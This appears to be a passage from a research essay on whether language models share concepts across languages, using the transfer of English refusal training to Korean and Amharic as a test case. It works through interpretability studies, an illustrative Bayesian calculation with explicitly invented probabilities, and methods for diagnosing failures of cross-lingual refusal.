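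Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, ran the most direct control for the influence of English. They trained models from scratch on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on four languages without English. They broke the activations into features and measured how evenly each feature responded across languages. In the 12-layer models, the features were most multilingual in the middle layers, even in the model trained without English, which shows that shared features in the middle layers don't depend on English. English still had some influence, because the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English text increased. The models are small, with fewer than 200 million parameters, and a feature that responds in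 five languages may not do the same job in each.

Grammar provides further evidence that models can share concepts across languages without using English words. Schut and colleagues rarely saw grammatical words in English, yet Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found that Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B often use the same features for a grammatical concept in many languages. When they removed only these multilingual features, the accuracy of classifiers for the concepts fell to near chance.

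Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements themselves. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied different probes to the same activations. The logit lens gave English much more weight than a probe that compared activations with those typical of each language. In the two models they followed through pretraining, the two kinds of probe seldom agreed. Nobody can observe a model's working language directly, so they can't determine which probe is right. They also found that instruction tuning barely shifted the estimates toward English, which is some evidence against the idea that English fine-tuning creates an English pathway that wasn't there before.

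Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, object that the middle layers aren't language-neutral either. They took parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences from European Parliament debates and averaged Llama 3.2 1B's vectors for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

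This is compatible with shared concepts. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging thousands of sentences cancels most of the variation in concepts and leaves the language part. Even a small language part can therefore move a sentence's vector closer to its own language's average. The model can represent the language of a sentence and still use one concept for all three languages.

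Interventions give better evidence, because they test what the model uses. Dumas and colleagues took Llama 2's activations for a word such as "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and inserted the average into a prompt asking for a translation from French to Chinese. The model gave the right Chinese word with a higher probability than when the researchers inserted activations from a single source prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability in this way. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging across languages should have made the translation worse. The result held in several other models, though only for simple words. It is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but not against an English pathway, because averaging would work just as well if the model mapped all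 five languages to one English-like vector.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, examined at which layers language and content take effect in translation. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other, then copied the activation at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, copying at layer 16 from a prompt that asked for English usually switched the output to English. Activations from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many sentences worked equally well. The sentence's content began to matter only at layer 17, and the choice of a target language other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less sharp in Llama.

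An English signal can therefore appear before the content does, so English words in the logit lens don't necessarily mean that the model processed the content in English. Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default. But the copied activations came from prompts that asked for English, so the signal may only reflect that request.

Larger models seem to mix shared and language-specific processing. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises a study that traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found subcircuits of both kinds, with English often dominating when languages compete. Overall, the evidence favours shared concepts in the middle layers that lie nearer to English when English dominated the training text. Literal translation into English isn't needed to explain the results, except in models that write out their reasoning in English. A test of shared concepts in those models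 has to keep the reasoning in the target language or turn it off.

The dispute has limited bearing on transfer, because a model that translated Korean into internal English and then checked for harm would still compute one harm variable for both languages. That variable would be a shared latent. But the model's concept of harm would not be independent of English, and it might miss distinctions that English doesn't express.

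Korean and Japanese both mark politeness in their verb endings, while English mostly doesn't, so politeness can be used to control for the influence of English wording. Researchers could train a model in Korean to respond differently to polite and casual versions of the same request, then test it in Japanese. If the rule transferred, it would be hard to attribute the transfer to English wording.

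### How much transfer should change a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little transfer can prove by itself. Suppose that exactly one of five explanations is true for a particular model. The table gives each explanation's starting probability, the chance that English refusal training would raise refusal in Korean if that explanation were true, and the chance that the model would then still answer Korean lookalikes. The two "after" columns are calculated from these numbers.

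| Explanation | Before | Chance of transfer | After transfer | Chance of answering lookalikes | After both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral concept of harm | 30% | 90% | 35% | 70% | 44% |
| One concept of harm, reached through English | 20% | 90% | 23% | 70% | 29% |
| General tendency to refuse | 20% | 80% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| Separate recognition of harm, shared refusal step | 20% | 80% | 21% | 60% | 22% |
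| Almost nothing in common | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% | Under 1% |

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an explanation is its starting probability times the probability of the result under that explanation, divided by the sum of those products over all five explanations. For the language-neutral concept, that is (0.30 × 0.90) / 0.78, or about 35%. Transfer nearly rules out the explanation that the languages have almost nothing in common, but it does little to distinguish the other four, because transfer was likely under all of them.

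The lookalikes are more informative, because they almost rule out a general tendency to refuse and raise the combined probability of the two explanations with a single harm variable from 58% to 74%. They can't distinguish between those two explanations, which make the same predictions.

Testing a base model, which has had no earlier safety training, would help distinguish a single harm variable from separate recognition. Suppose selective transfer in such a model has a 60% chance of occurring if there is a single variable, and only a 10% chance if recognition is separate. Observing it would then multiply the odds in favour of a single variable by six, from about 3.3 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

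Failure to transfer can be more informative than success, but only in a language the model handles well. If refusal in Korean didn't rise, the probability of a language-neutral concept would fall from 30% to 14%. In Amharic, transfer might fail for many reasons even if the concept were shared. If each of the first four explanations gave only a 40% chance of transfer to Amharic, a failure would lower the probability only from 30% to 29%.

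### Finding the cause of a failure

At least four problems can stop refusal from reaching a language. The model may not understand the request, or it may understand the request without representing it as harmful. It may also represent the harm too weakly to pass its usual threshold, or in a form that never reaches the refusal mechanism. Three observations separate the simplest version of each:

| Cause of failure | Picks the correct English translation of the request | Classifier trained in that language separates harmful requests from lookalikes | Effect of adding the same amount of the refusal direction to every request |
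|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the language | No | No | Refuses harmful requests and lookalikes about equally |
| No concept of harm in that language | Yes | No | Refuses harmful requests and lookalikes about equally |
| Shifted threshold | Yes | Yes | Refuses harmful requests and still answers lookalikes |
| Concept doesn't reach the refusal mechanism | Yes | Yes | Refuses both about equally, or neither |

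In these tests, the model should choose among several similar translations, because it may understand Amharic better than it writes it. The classifier should learn from examples in the target language, unlike Balani and Panda's classifier. A real failure can also have several causes, and their mix can differ between models, as it did between Gemma and Qwen after Aziz and colleagues' intervention.

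Of the four causes, only a missing concept of harm is direct evidence against a shared concept. If the model doesn't understand the request, the request doesn't test the concept. If the threshold has shifted or the signal gets lost later, the model may well represent harm in the other language as it does in English.

Harrasse and colleagues found signs that failures can arise before or after the middle layers, whose features are shared across languages. Their models split Arabic words into small fragments, so the first few layers had to reassemble the words before doing much else. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Arabic, Chinese or German, the largest changes came in the late layers, which turn shared features into words of a particular language. These were failures of ordinary text prediction, but a refusal could fail in the same layers.

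Reasoning in English can introduce misunderstandings too. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, but sometimes mistranslate the question. Reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided some of these errors. A model that mistranslated a Korean request would be judging a different request from the one the user made.

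Qian and Scherrer's copying method could help locate a failure. They also used it on reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When they copied the activation from the correct run of the same question, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 22% if they copied at layer 16 and 71% if they copied at layer 17. When they copied activations from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

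Researchers could do the same with a harmful request in English and Amharic. If refusal returns when they copy the English activation from the layer where harm first becomes detectable, the later layers work in Amharic and the problem lies earlier. If refusal returns only when they copy activations from much later layers, the harm signal is probably getting lost in the layers between. Copying activations from harmless English requests would show whether the procedure itself causes refusals.

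A repair can also work for an unexpected reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined a method that improves mathematics in a model's weaker languages by removing language-specific activations. Switching the worked examples and answer cue to English or Chinese, while keeping the problem in its original language, produced similar gains without removing any activations, although the answers then came in the new language. An experiment that adds an English refusal direction to Amharic prompts should therefore include a version with an English cue and no added direction. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefit of a more familiar language for a repaired connection between harm and refusal.

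### Transfer and natural latents

Even a well-controlled demonstration of transfer would not settle whether the shared variable is a natural latent. Transfer is mainly evidence about one of the two conditions, redundancy, which requires that the variable can be worked out from any single version of a request. If training in English changes what the model does in Korean, the model probably extracts something from the Korean text that it also extracts from English.

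The resemblance is loose, because redundancy concerns the same request in both languages, while most transfer studies compare overall rates. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and 80 of their Korean translations. It may have refused the same 80 requests in both languages, or the two sets of refusals may have as few as 60 requests in common, fewer than the 64 expected if the decisions were independent. Researchers who use translated tests could check this without new experiments by reporting how often the model makes the same decision about both versions of a request.

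Transfer doesn't test mediation. An example from Wentworth and Lorell shows why that matters. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The median of each batch records whether heads or tails came up more often, and unless the coin is close to fair, both batches give the same answer. The median is therefore roughly redundant. But it fails mediation because, unlike the bias, it doesn't account for everything the batches have in common. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives the same median as one that lands heads 90% of the time.

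A decision to refuse is like the median, and like harmfulness in the earlier example of four requests. The model may recover it from either the English or the Korean version of a request, but the two versions have much more in common than whether a model should refuse them. Transfer can't show that a natural latent over the translations exists.

The theorem about Alice and Bob also concerns two separate observers, whereas sharing inside one model could result from how that network happened to learn.

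Transfer is still arguably supporting evidence for shared concepts. If harm is a real regularity that appears in both English and Korean text, a network with limited capacity can save space by computing it once. A common variable would save less if harm were only a loose collection of cues specific to each language, and transfer would then be more surprising. The model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English slightly strengthens this argument, since its shared features can't be a by-product of English dominance.

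The main argument against treating transfer as evidence that harm is a natural concept is that a natural concept need not transfer, as in the earlier case of a model with separate weights for each language. A failure to transfer would therefore hardly reduce confidence that harm is natural. This means that successful transfer can't raise that confidence much unless it was unlikely to begin with, and it is common in well-resourced languages. Variables that nobody would call natural also transfer. For example, a preference about answer length seems to have transferred from one language to another in some of Wu and colleagues' reward models.

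The argument against treating transfer as evidence of shared concepts seems stronger the more the claim is about naturalness, meaning that a different model or a person would need the same variable to make sense of the texts. Transfer with good controls can be substantial evidence that one model extracts a common variable from two languages, but it is only weak evidence that the variable is natural in this sense.
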